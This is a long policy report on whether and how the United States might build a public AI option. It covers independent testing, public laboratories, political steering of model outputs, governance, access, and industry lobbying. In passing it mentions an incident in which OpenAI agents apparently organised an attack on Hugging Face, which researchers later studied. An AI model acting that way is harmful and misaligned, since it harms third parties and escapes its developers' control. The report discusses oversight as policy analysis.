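A publicly funded tester would still need a developer's permission to examine its models unless the law gave it a right of access. The European Union took a step towards such a right in June 2026, when it set up a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the European Commission to a concrete risk from a model and so trigger its powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Stan points out that this leaves open who pays for the compute. Public compute and legal access are each much more useful with the other, which is a point in favour of California's proposal to combine a public testing cluster with compulsory outside tests.

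### A public laboratory at the frontier

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to develop frontier models as well as test them. A public laboratory would have no shareholders and would lose few sales by waiting, so it could delay a model's release for as long as its testers wanted. It could also publish failures that a company might prefer not to disclose.

No government openly runs such a laboratory, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that public bodies face deadlines too. Chile's mayors had no shareholders, but they hurried to open pharmacies before an election. The Apertus team cut short its large model's training for the sake of the next version. A laboratory that depended on Congress for its annual budget would have good reason to announce something impressive before the budget vote.

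A public laboratory might also make the private ones less careful. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, so it can spend three months testing a new model and still release it first. If a public laboratory starts up one month behind the leader and offers its models to the same customers, the leader has only one month to test if it wants to release first. It may then cut its tests short, even if the public laboratory is careful with its own models.

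Supporters can reply that this happens only if the laboratory competes for customers. It could promise to release nothing until companies were selling equally capable models, which would leave the leader its three months. That promise would rule out the competitive baseline that Sanders and Schneier want, at least for the newest models. It also might not reassure a foreign government, which would see a state laboratory building powerful AI and could speed up its own work. Schneier and Sanders's plan to take over OpenAI and Anthropic avoids part of the problem, because it changes who owns two existing competitors without adding a third.

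A laboratory that stayed well behind the frontier would cost far less and worry nobody, but it would miss the newest dangers. Apertus trails other open-weight models at multi-step work, so its agents would probably never have organised anything like the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who studied only Apertus would have had no warning of it.

Weaker models are still useful for some safety research. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI's agents developed their behavior, and outsiders can't retrace the training of a closed model. Apertus's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, so a researcher can find when in training a behavior appears and examine the data the model had just been trained on. This works only for behaviors that a small model shows.

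Publishing a model's weights is risky because they cannot be recalled. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted access to it. A government that had published the same model's weights could not have done this, because thousands of other people would have had copies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, warns that requiring AI systems to be fully open may increase the risk of misuse. For Apertus the risk is small, since anyone who wants to do harm can already download a much better model. That would not be true of a public model at the frontier, and its developers would have to choose between publishing the weights and keeping them secret, as the companies do.

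The easiest way for a public option to contribute to safety is to set a good example. If a company tells a regulator that it can't respect website owners' objections to copying or list its training data, the regulator can point to Apertus, which does both. In a talk, Apertus's technical lead, Schlag (2026), named only public bodies, universities and non-profit institutes as developers that publish everything about their models. All the developers he listed as closed were companies.

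That pattern also shows that the example has had little effect so far. A company can answer that Apertus is weak because of its developers' scruples. This is hard to disprove, because Apertus was also built with fewer chips and a smaller staff than its commercial rivals. Openness doesn't guarantee care in other respects, since Prelude was not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

### What citizens could demand of a public model

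If a federal agency ran a chatbot, a user who suspected that it gave bad advice about disability benefits could request its instructions, its test results and other people's complaints under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency could withhold some records, such as classified ones, but it would have to give a legal reason. Users have no such right against a company. Critics of Direct File obtained its users' comments, whereas Intuit's plans to oppose government tax software came out only through ProPublica's reporting.

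Auditors have even stronger powers. An inspector general has a legal right to an agency's records, whereas METR had to be invited. The Treasury's inspector general examined Direct File's costs and take-up. Congress can call an agency's head to a hearing, cut the budget or rewrite the programme's rules, and voters can replace the president who appointed that head.

She could also go to court. The Constitution limits what government may do to people but mostly doesn't apply to companies, so an agency whose chatbot treated users differently because of their religion would face a constitutional claim. Courts would help much less if her complaint was that the chatbot had a political slant. Under the Supreme Court's government-speech doctrine, the government may favour one viewpoint when it speaks for itself, as in a campaign against smoking, and a judge might treat a public chatbot's answers as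 government speech.

Companies can be held accountable too. Attorneys general got $141 million from Intuit, and unhappy customers can leave. The advantage of public ownership also shrinks if the government uses contractors, as it does at Oak Ridge, because the Freedom of Information Act may not cover records that only the contractor holds. The Act does not cover Public AI, the non-profit that offers Apertus online, because it is not a government agency.

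An agency can provide much of this accountability by running the service, whoever trained the model. If it hosted Google's Gemma, it could publish the instructions it gave the model and the model's test results and error rate. To disclose the training data as well, it would have to host a fully open model such as Apertus or OLMo and accept weaker answers.

### When the government edits the answers

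The powers that let citizens correct a public model also let officials bias its answers. The United States has been testing how far a president can influence the output of AI models, though so far only those the government buys. The White House's *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

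The first principle is hard to object to, and the complaint behind the second had some basis. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in generated pictures. But DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its list of DEI ideas includes unconscious bias, which psychologists have studied extensively and disagree about. A developer that took the list literally might train a model to avoid the subject, which would work against truth-seeking.

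Officials have softened the order in practice. In guidance to agencies titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget director, Vought (2025), restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI" and mostly asked vendors for documents. Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), wrote that the guidance read more like the rules for a high-risk contract. The Department of Energy (2026), whose laboratories would be an obvious home for a public model, put the guidance into effect in a letter with the same title as Vought's.

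The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued new contract terms in the autumn of 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone and that vendors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time. A June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The Pentagon issued guidance in October to apply the president's two principles to its purchases, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

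A public model would have less protection from this sort of pressure than a private one. The General Services Administration softened its terms after receiving more than 75 comments, including many critical ones from industry. A vendor can also refuse the contract and keep selling the same model to other customers. The staff of a government laboratory work for the officials who write the rules, so they could neither contest the terms nor refuse them.

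The order covers wholly owned government corporations such as the TVA, so a "TVA for AI" would have to follow it when buying models. It told the budget director to specify when the principles should apply to models that agencies build themselves. Under Vought's guidance, each agency makes that decision but should document how it trained and evaluated its model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. A later president could also replace the order with one that names a different dogma, so a public model's answers on contested subjects could change with each administration.

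Private ownership is no guarantee against this either. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models with the same political requests, changing only the setting between China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. This closely matches earlier findings that Chinese censors tolerate some criticism but suppress attempts to organise.

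Liu and colleagues can't show that Chinese law caused the pattern, because the models also differ in their training data and design. But law is probably part of the explanation, since China requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, and companies develop most of its best-known models. Any restriction in a model's weights is in every copy, so a public agency abroad that hosted one of these models might import the restriction too.

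Both governments and private owners may steer models to suit their politics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the methods that make models follow human wishes, lists state efforts to do this in Vietnam, Russia and Iran, among others. It also mentions Elon Musk, who said he would "fix" his model Grok's answers on subjects such as left-wing violence. A country with one public model and several private ones has some protection from both kinds of owner. That protection depends on people being free to use other models, so a school system that allowed only the public one would lose it.

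### Boards, charters and votes

The traditional American way to keep politicians out of a public body is to give it a board whose members the president can't dismiss without cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will too. The Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board wouldn't have.

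Lawyers for such a board would have one argument left, that it would not wield executive power. The Court was concerned with bodies that do, for example by issuing binding rules or suing people, and a board that only offered a model would do neither. But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, and it overruled the 1935 case that had been the basis for protecting such boards.

Congress could still write voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, which on most boards would give the minority party a veto. Suppose an AI board has seven members, four of them from the president's party, and needs five votes to change the rules for the model's behaviour. If the president dismissed the other three, the remaining four still couldn't change those rules. They also couldn't approve a new version of the model if that required five votes,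 and a model needs replacing within months. Congress would therefore have to require five votes only for changes to the rules and let a simple majority approve new versions.

States have more room, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal executive. A president could not directly control a model run by a state university, but a governor could still influence it, and so could Congress, which funds much of the university's research.

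A published charter instead leaves the owner in control but makes changes visible. *Apertus*'s charter draws on what its developers consider Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked Swiss residents whether they agreed with the charter, then had another language model use it to judge Apertus's answers on controversial topics during training. If a later government rewrote the charter, anybody could compare the two texts and keep using the old model.

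People agree more easily on neutrality than on what a neutral answer to a particular question would be, and in training the judging model decides. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which members of the public helped to write a model's principles. The organisers dropped a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another that put personal responsibility above collective welfare, because groups of participants disagreed about them. They also dropped a statement that AI should not learn the principles of DEI, because too few people agreed with it. A year later the White House made the same idea central to its order. The low agreement with that statement suggests that a president's idea of neutrality may differ from the public's, though it doesn't mean that participants wanted the opposite.

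A third design gives control to the users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villages manage shared pastures and irrigation without a private owner or a state ministry. In the arrangements that lasted, the people affected by the rules could help change them, and those who checked compliance answered to the users. This could work for universities that share a computing cluster, because they know one another and can tell who is using too much, but not for millions of strangers using a chatbot. Garrido-Merchán also acknowledges a compute bottleneck, and a government that supplies a group's chips can limit the group's independence.

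### Who still lacks access

More than a billion people use AI, and most of the big companies offer a free version. Anyone with an internet connection can already get better answers from one of these than from Apertus, so the case for a public service is weakest for ordinary consumers, even though serving them would be cheap. At the $1 to $10 per million tokens in the earlier server example, a person who uses 10,000 tokens a day, or 3.65 million a year, would cost between $4 and $37 a year to serve. Serving a million such people would cost at most $37 million a year. They would get some privacy and some insurance in case companies stop giving AI away.

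Publishing a model's weights does little for these consumers, who would still need somebody to run the model. Stinckwich and colleagues note that no AI system had yet been formally recognized as a *digital public good*, a label for open technology that serves development goals.

Researchers have a much stronger claim, because a free chatbot is no use to somebody who wants to train a model, alter one or measure what happens inside it. NAIRR serves such people, but on a small scale. Grants for commercial cloud time, like CloudBank's, would meet the same need for many projects without any public machines. They are a weaker substitute where a university can run its own computers more cheaply or where a project studies the companies themselves.

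Public agencies can buy whatever AI they like, but they lack control over it. The questions an agency asks a model can reveal what it is investigating or planning, even if each one looks harmless. The General Services Administration's new terms call this information "government usage context". A contract can forbid a vendor to misuse it, but an agency that hosts a model on its own machines, as Ticino does, doesn't have to send that information to anyone.

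The new terms also favour the public models slightly. Contractors need not apply the government's foreign-control requirements to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and data along with the weights. Apertus appears to qualify for this exemption, which does not cover models such as Kimi and Gemma that are published only as weights.

The market is most likely to neglect speakers of small languages. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has only tens of thousands of speakers, and nearly all of them also speak German, so a company that ignores it loses almost no customers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues included Romansh and Swiss German in Apertus's training data. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, cites SEA-LION as another public project that serves under-represented languages.

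A special model may not be the best way to help Romansh speakers. Apertus only roughly matches a smaller commercial model on multilingual tests, and commercial models keep improving. Text and recordings in Romansh keep their value longer. If a government collects and publishes them under a free licence, every developer can use them, including the companies whose products Romansh speakers already have on their phones. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend treating local-language data as shared infrastructure, and the Protein Data Bank worked in the same way. Some communities may not want companies to profit from their language, and they should have a say in the terms before anyone publishes the recordings.

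| Goal | Cheapest layer that would serve it | What that layer would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: independent tests of companies' models | Compute, held in reserve for testers; about $400,000 for an inquiry like the one by Wijk and colleagues | A legal right to see transcripts and unreleased models |
| Safety: research on how training shapes behaviour | Compute, used on fully open models that already exist | Behaviour that appears only at the frontier |
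| Safety: a frontier developer without shareholders | Model; perhaps $20 billion a year if it needed a $100 billion data centre | Racing, political deadlines and the choice over publishing weights |
| Safety: an example of careful practice | Model, well below the frontier, as with Apertus | Any duty on companies to follow it |
| Accountability: how a public service answers people | Inference, with published instructions and test results | What the model learned from, unless it is fully open |
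| Accountability: protection from political control | No layer; voting rules and a published charter cost little | A government determined to replace the model or cut its budget |
| Access for consumers | Inference | Very little that free commercial versions don't already offer |
| Access for researchers | Compute | Salaries |
| Access for public agencies | Inference, on the agency's own machines | Staff to run it, and good search |
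| Access for speakers of small languages | Data | Companies' willingness to use it |

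## The opposition a public AI option should expect

Many of the cheap ways to make AI safer or spread it more widely, such as reserving computing time for testers or publishing recordings in Romansh, would reduce AI companies' sales by almost nothing, but a good free assistant or a public supplier of AI to government agencies would take some of those sales. Neither exists on any scale in the United States, so any forecast of how the companies would respond has to start from what earlier incumbents did.

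### Eight levers in five fights

The table lists what incumbents tried and a few actions by others that helped them. For example, two states took the FCC to court over city broadband, and a DOGE official ordered the end of Direct File. A dash means the lever played no real part.

| Case | Legal ban | Non-compete pact | Weakened design | Starved budget | Lawsuit | Publicity | Price cuts | Co-option |
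|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | Partly worked: the 1959 fence | – | – | Failed: bonds replaced federal money | Failed, after years of delay | Backfired: federal inquiry | Neighbouring companies cut rates; TVA survived | Failed: Willkie's offer to buy all its power |
| City broadband | Worked in 16 states | – | Worked: imputed costs, territorial limits | – | Worked: states beat the FCC | Failed in Holland, Michigan | Frozen cable rates; networks survived | – |
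| Health insurance | – | – | Worked: negotiated rates, then removal | – | – | Unclear: $86.2 million through the Chamber | – | Worked later: insurers sell three states' "public" plans |
| Student loans | Failed: the 40 percent cap | – | Worked until 2010: no phase-in | Failed: harsher cost rules | – | – | Payments to colleges instead; scandal | Came after defeat: lenders became contractors |
| Tax filing | Failed: clause cut from the 2025 budget bill | Worked, 2002–2019 | – | Worked: the 2025 stop order | – | Failed to prevent the pilot | – | Worked: Free File |

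Incumbents had the least success when they appealed to the public. Comcast lost the vote in Holland, and the power industry's propaganda gave Roosevelt a campaign issue. The effect of the $86.2 million that insurers spent against the health care bill is harder to judge, because the bill became law without the public option, the part that threatened them most.

Incumbents did much better when they had to persuade only a few officials or legislators and did so before the public service opened. The IRS signed its promise when it had no filing tool and little money. North Carolina's legislators let Greenlight continue but stopped networks that did not yet exist. Later, the same methods met resistance from people who stood to lose something. The 1959 law could keep the TVA from growing, but nobody managed to close it.

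How well a public service's customers are organised seems to matter more to its survival than how many there are. Direct File closed after a season with nearly 300,000 users, who each used it alone once a year and had no organisation to speak for them. The TVA, by contrast, sold to cities and cooperatives, and direct lending ran through colleges, which have staff, budgets and a member of Congress.

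Lawsuits against earlier public projects mostly delayed them, as they did the TVA. Delay would harm a public AI model more than a dam, because a model held up for two years by an injunction would be obsolete by its release. In *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018), a federal appeals court agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis company, that the Army had broken the law by seeking custom-built intelligence software without properly checking whether a commercial product would meet its needs. An agency that commissioned its own AI model should expect the same complaint.

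A public option is partly meant to make incumbents cut their prices. Those cuts defeat it only if it then has too few customers to cover its fixed costs, or if politicians judge it by its customer numbers.

Co-option was the companies' cheapest tactic and lasted longest. It works only when a public body lacks something the companies have. The IRS had no money for software, Washington State couldn't make hospitals join its plans, and NAIRR lacks chips.

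### The fights nobody remembers

These five cases are well known because somebody fought over them, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose governments propose 100 public services. Incumbents fight 20 of them and stop 12, and 20 of the other 80 fail for ordinary reasons. Anyone who studies only the fights will find that 8 of 20 services survived, or 40 percent, while the survival rate for all 100 is 68 percent.

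The famous cases leave out many successes. Community Networks maps 400 city broadband networks, and few people could name more than two. The famous cases also leave out some failures, such as a city council that dropped its plan after one call from the cable company. We can therefore learn a fair amount from them about how incumbents fight, but little about how often they do. For research computing, NAIRR is a better guide, and the industry has helped to supply it.

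### What AI companies have said about public computing

No known record shows an AI company lobbying against public computing or a public model. The industry has publicly supported public computing. In March 2024, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress wrote to California's Senate to oppose SB 1047, the first bill to include CalCompute. But in the letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) called CalCompute "commendable" and predicted that the cluster would speed up the development of applications. A month earlier, the group had supported the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent. Another trade group, CCIA (2024), criticized SB 1047 that August for its "untenable liability risks".

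TechNet's *The Legislation Codifies the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* announced a letter supporting the CREATE AI Act from a group that later opposed SB 53's safety rules. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic urged Congress to pass the act in November 2024. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which spent insurers' money opposing health reform in 2009, organised support for NAIRR in its *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization 7 19* (2023).

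Anthropic supported SB 53 by its last committee stage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A letter from a California congresswoman (Matsui, 2025) quotes OpenAI as "pleased" with the law. The companies almost certainly knew about the computing part, because the Economic Security Project (2025), whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill, advertised it as "a public option for cloud computing". But they were responding to the whole bill, and the safety rules mattered far more to them.

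None of these bills proposed a public assistant or a public model, so the companies have had no occasion to oppose one on the record. Private opposition would not necessarily appear in lobbying filings. Any claim about how they would treat a public model is therefore an inference from their interests.

### What they have spent

The large AI companies can afford to fight a public option. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. By comparison, Intuit spent half of the $7.5 million in all of 2024.

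The election money is much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of it went through *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another leading donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit related to Public First (WYSU, 2026), on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

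The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, and Sledge found that 42 percent of it went to a single New York race. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First backed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little from his defeat. Fortune (2026) concluded that month that AI companies were getting very little in return across 35 elections.

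A page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu gives a more flattering number, reporting that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries. Backing likely winners produces such a record. In the general election, the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and its biggest bet in a competitive race lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

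The two networks spent their money on regulation, much of it opposing each other. A free public assistant would take customers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might be the first issue on which their political money was on the same side.

### Preemption

Twice in 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws, but opposition in both parties defeated both attempts, according to NOTUS. Republican lawmakers circulated the second proposal that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and dropped it from the annual defence bill in December. In June 2026, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move since December 2025, including a presidential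 order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

State broadband laws stopped cities from selling internet access, whereas the AI proposals would stop states from regulating AI developers. A state could presumably still build a computing cluster, because that wouldn't regulate anyone.

CalCompute's funding might not survive if it came from the surcharge on safety checks that California's officials proposed. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argues that a draft federal bill's ban on state rules about AI "development" would reach almost any rule about how a model behaves, because companies do most of their safety work during training. If the campaign group is right, the ban could cancel both California's compulsory checks and the surcharge. The same bill would open NAIRR to young companies, so it would widen access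 to federal public computing while possibly cutting off money for California's.

### Half-price Claude

In June 2026 California announced a contract giving its agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price, StateScoop reported. The General Services Administration had announced even cheaper introductory deals for federal agencies in August 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic each charging $1.

The earlier price model shows why such discounts could undermine a public supplier. In the model, private firms charge 46.67 and have a unit cost of 20, while the public seller's unit cost is 30. Half price is 23.33, which undercuts the public seller and still leaves the firms a small profit. If agencies buy a tenth of the firms' output, the discount reduces the firms' profit by about 124, compared with 722 if a public seller served everybody. A vendor facing a public rival that served only agencies would therefore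 do well to cut prices only for agencies.

Taxpayers gain from such a discount while it lasts. But a legislature may cancel the public supplier because the private one has become cheap, and the private price may then rise.

Nothing suggests that this explains the California deal. The state had left CalCompute out of its budget the month before, so Anthropic had no public rival. Competition with OpenAI and Google for a very large customer is enough to explain the deal.

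### Who would lose what

The forecasts in this table are inferences from what each kind of company sells. "Closed-model laboratories" are firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models' weights private.

| Public option | Chip makers | Cloud companies | Closed-model laboratories | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing, partly from companies (NAIRR) | For | For | For | For |
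| Research computing that the state owns (CalCompute) | For | Indifferent | Indifferent, unless they pay for it | For |
| Public cloud selling at cost to young companies | For | Against | Split | For |
| Service running open-weight models for agencies | For | Against, unless they host it | Against | For |
| Free assistant close to the best in quality | For | Against, unless they host it | Strongly against | Split |

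Nvidia gains from nearly all of these proposals because a public buyer needs chips too. That would change if a public body bought mainly from Nvidia's rivals or became large enough to dictate prices, as Medicare does to hospitals. In 2009, hospitals and doctors fought a public insurer as hard as insurers did because they feared it would dictate prices to them.

Cloud companies are happy to supply a programme for people who can't pay. They have more reason to dislike the clause in Obernolte and Trahan's draft that would let NAIRR sell computing at cost to young companies. But keeping NAIRR's budget small would protect them just as well as fighting the clause.

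The closed-model laboratories have the most to lose from a free assistant, but only if it is good. Apertus does not threaten them, but a service running the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind the leaders, might. Losing 330,000 subscribers would cost a laboratory that charges $20 a month $79 million a year, the same amount that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026.

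A public supplier of AI to government agencies would probably face opposition out of proportion to its size, because a few vendors with existing contracts would bear the losses. These vendors include the AI laboratories as well as Palantir and other firms that adapt models for government.

Developers of open-weight models give away the models a public service would need. Amazon or Google could gain users and influence if agencies adopted Ergo or Gemma. But Google also sells chips, cloud computing and a closed model, and Amazon rents out data centres. Such companies would probably defend whichever business earns them the most.

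### The free-market case

Some opponents would object even if no company lost money. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the most direct case against Klein's idea in the Washington Examiner. He argued that government can send out Social Security cheques but is badly set up to build commercial products, citing the failed launch of Healthcare.gov. "A government AI would be obsolete before it was finished," he wrote. He added that it would have to bid against the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, and that legislators would fight over where to put the data centre and impose conditions such as using only union workers.

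Apertus is some evidence for his argument, since it was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. His argument is much weaker against a government that downloads a finished model and runs it. His worry about politics applies whether a government builds a model or downloads one. He expected the party in power to decide how much a public model trusted the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*, and a president has already told agencies which "dogmas" the models they buy should avoid.

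Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, argues against nationalisation and public shareholdings. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and he fears that officials would replace that process with their own choices. This objection is weaker against a public option, which would leave private sellers competing alongside it. His argument about capture applies better. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who later helped to abolish the federal board that set airline routes and fares. Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on. An agency that relied on Microsoft and Nvidia for donated computing would face the same temptation.

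In *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026), Michael Bloomberg also argued against the government owning shares in AI companies. He warned that lobbying budgets and political connections would then decide which companies succeed, and that taxpayers would end up paying for bailouts. If AI companies pay too little tax, he would fix the tax code. He called OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake a red flag, because the biggest firms could use the government's stake in them to block smaller ones. This is a good argument against owning shares, but it has little bearing on a public competitor, which could put competitive pressure on the biggest firms.

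Wayne Crews, also of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects to government being what the institute's *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create "Misalignment by Design"* calls "a partner, funder, regulator, and customer simultaneously". California is already close to that, since it both regulates Anthropic and buys from it. The surcharge would also make the public cluster depend on fees from the companies it helps to test. The institute's *Misalignment by design* adds that whoever controls computing power can ration it to suit political priorities. The NAIRR draft reserves a share of computing time for safety and other public purposes, so somebody would have to decide which uses qualify.

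These critics don't speak for the industry. In *Welcome to the Machine*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that OpenAI's call for a new industrial policy would help a handful of dominant firms. AI Now, on the left, made a similar criticism of NAIRR. Huddleston of the Cato Institute, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, likewise objects to giving government any power to pick winners. Free-market groups would side with incumbents against a public assistant but oppose them over a subsidy.

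### Taxpayers, neighbours and safety advocates

Fiscal conservatives will object to the cost of a public option, and dedicated taxes won't satisfy all of them. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* criticised Senator Mark Kelly's plan to tax large AI companies for job training and infrastructure. It argued that a tax on one industry could grow too large, pay for programmes of doubtful value and leave companies with less to reinvest, though it acknowledged a precedent in the levy on telephone companies that pays for rural service. The same objections would apply to Sanders and Schneier's token tax and to California's surcharge.

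Local opposition to data centres has become formidable, and a new public one would probably face it too. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. A pro-data-centre arm of Leading the Future had spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed, but it started running advertisements only in mid-October. Residents who dislike the noise, the water use or the electricity prices would have little reason to care whether a data centre was publicly owned.

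The position of safety advocates is harder to predict. The groups behind SB 53 supported CalCompute, and they would probably welcome computing time for outside testers. A public frontier laboratory might worry them if it made the private ones hurry. They could also oppose a bill that expands public computing because of the rest of the bill. Obernolte and Trahan's draft contains the biggest planned expansion of NAIRR's users, but Roll Call reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

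Polls show support for a public option, with reservations. In September 2023 the firm SSRS surveyed 1,006 Americans for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs. Economic Security Project's *Americans Oppose Big Tech Dominance of AI* (2023) reports that 73 percent would support a publicly run cloud to compete with big technology companies. Another question found 81 percent support for building a cloud for scientists "instead of paying big tech", a phrase that invites agreement.

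One question did include the counterargument that outsourcing could help with "big government". 62 percent still wanted the government to have its own AI experts, compared with 77 percent who supported a team of such experts in a question without the counterargument. The two questions were not identical, but support would probably fall similarly once opponents bought advertisements.

The survey is three years old and didn't ask about a public model. A more recent Gallup poll, cited by the Campaign Legal Center, found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Many people may support a public cloud but oppose having its data centres near them. The public option for health insurance was also popular in 2009, but it failed.

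### Designs that could survive

The TVA had a law and funding from the beginning and later earned its own revenue. NAIRR has a little funding but no law establishing it, while CalCompute was created by law but has no funding. A public AI service would be safest with a law, funding and fees from customers who can pay, because a later Congress or legislature could then do it less damage.

A public AI option should also begin on existing machines, as the TVA began with Wilson Dam. It could use a university supercomputer centre, whose neighbours are already used to it. Those machines can run an open-weight model of moderate size but can't train a frontier model.

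Selling the service through organisations would give it defenders, because a county library system or a group of hospitals that relied on a public assistant could send someone to a budget hearing. Individual users probably wouldn't do that, even if there were millions of them, just as Direct File's users didn't.

A public AI service needs to settle how it will count its costs before it opens, because critics of the TVA, Chattanooga's broadband and direct lending all disputed the public seller's accounting. An outside auditor could approve and publish the rule for dividing a data centre's cost between researchers and a public chatbot. Charging the full unit cost to organisations that can pay would address the complaint about unfair subsidy, but would make the service less attractive than a discounted private one.

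A public AI law could easily forbid the government to promise not to compete with private companies, as the March 2026 bill to revive Direct File would. It could just as easily require that at least some of the computing run on publicly owned machines, so that the service could continue if a company withdrew its donation.

### Signs that the forecast is wrong

Companies will probably support public computing for research but resist, mostly out of public view, a good public assistant or a public supplier of AI to government agencies. Congress could test the forecast of support for research computing in 2027. If Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia opposed the CREATE AI Act, or lobbied against money for NAIRR while its users were still researchers, the forecast would be too optimistic.

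California could provide another test. AI companies will probably fight the surcharge. If the legislature instead paid for CalCompute from general taxes and the companies still opposed it, they would be objecting to public ownership itself.

The forecast of opposition would be too pessimistic if a state opened an assistant nearly as capable as the best available, thousands of people dropped their subscriptions, and OpenAI and Anthropic neither lobbied against it nor cut their prices. The forecast about discounts is the easiest to check, because government contracts are often public. If vendors offer the same discounts to states with no plans for a public supplier as to states that are building one, the threat of public competition isn't causing the discounts.
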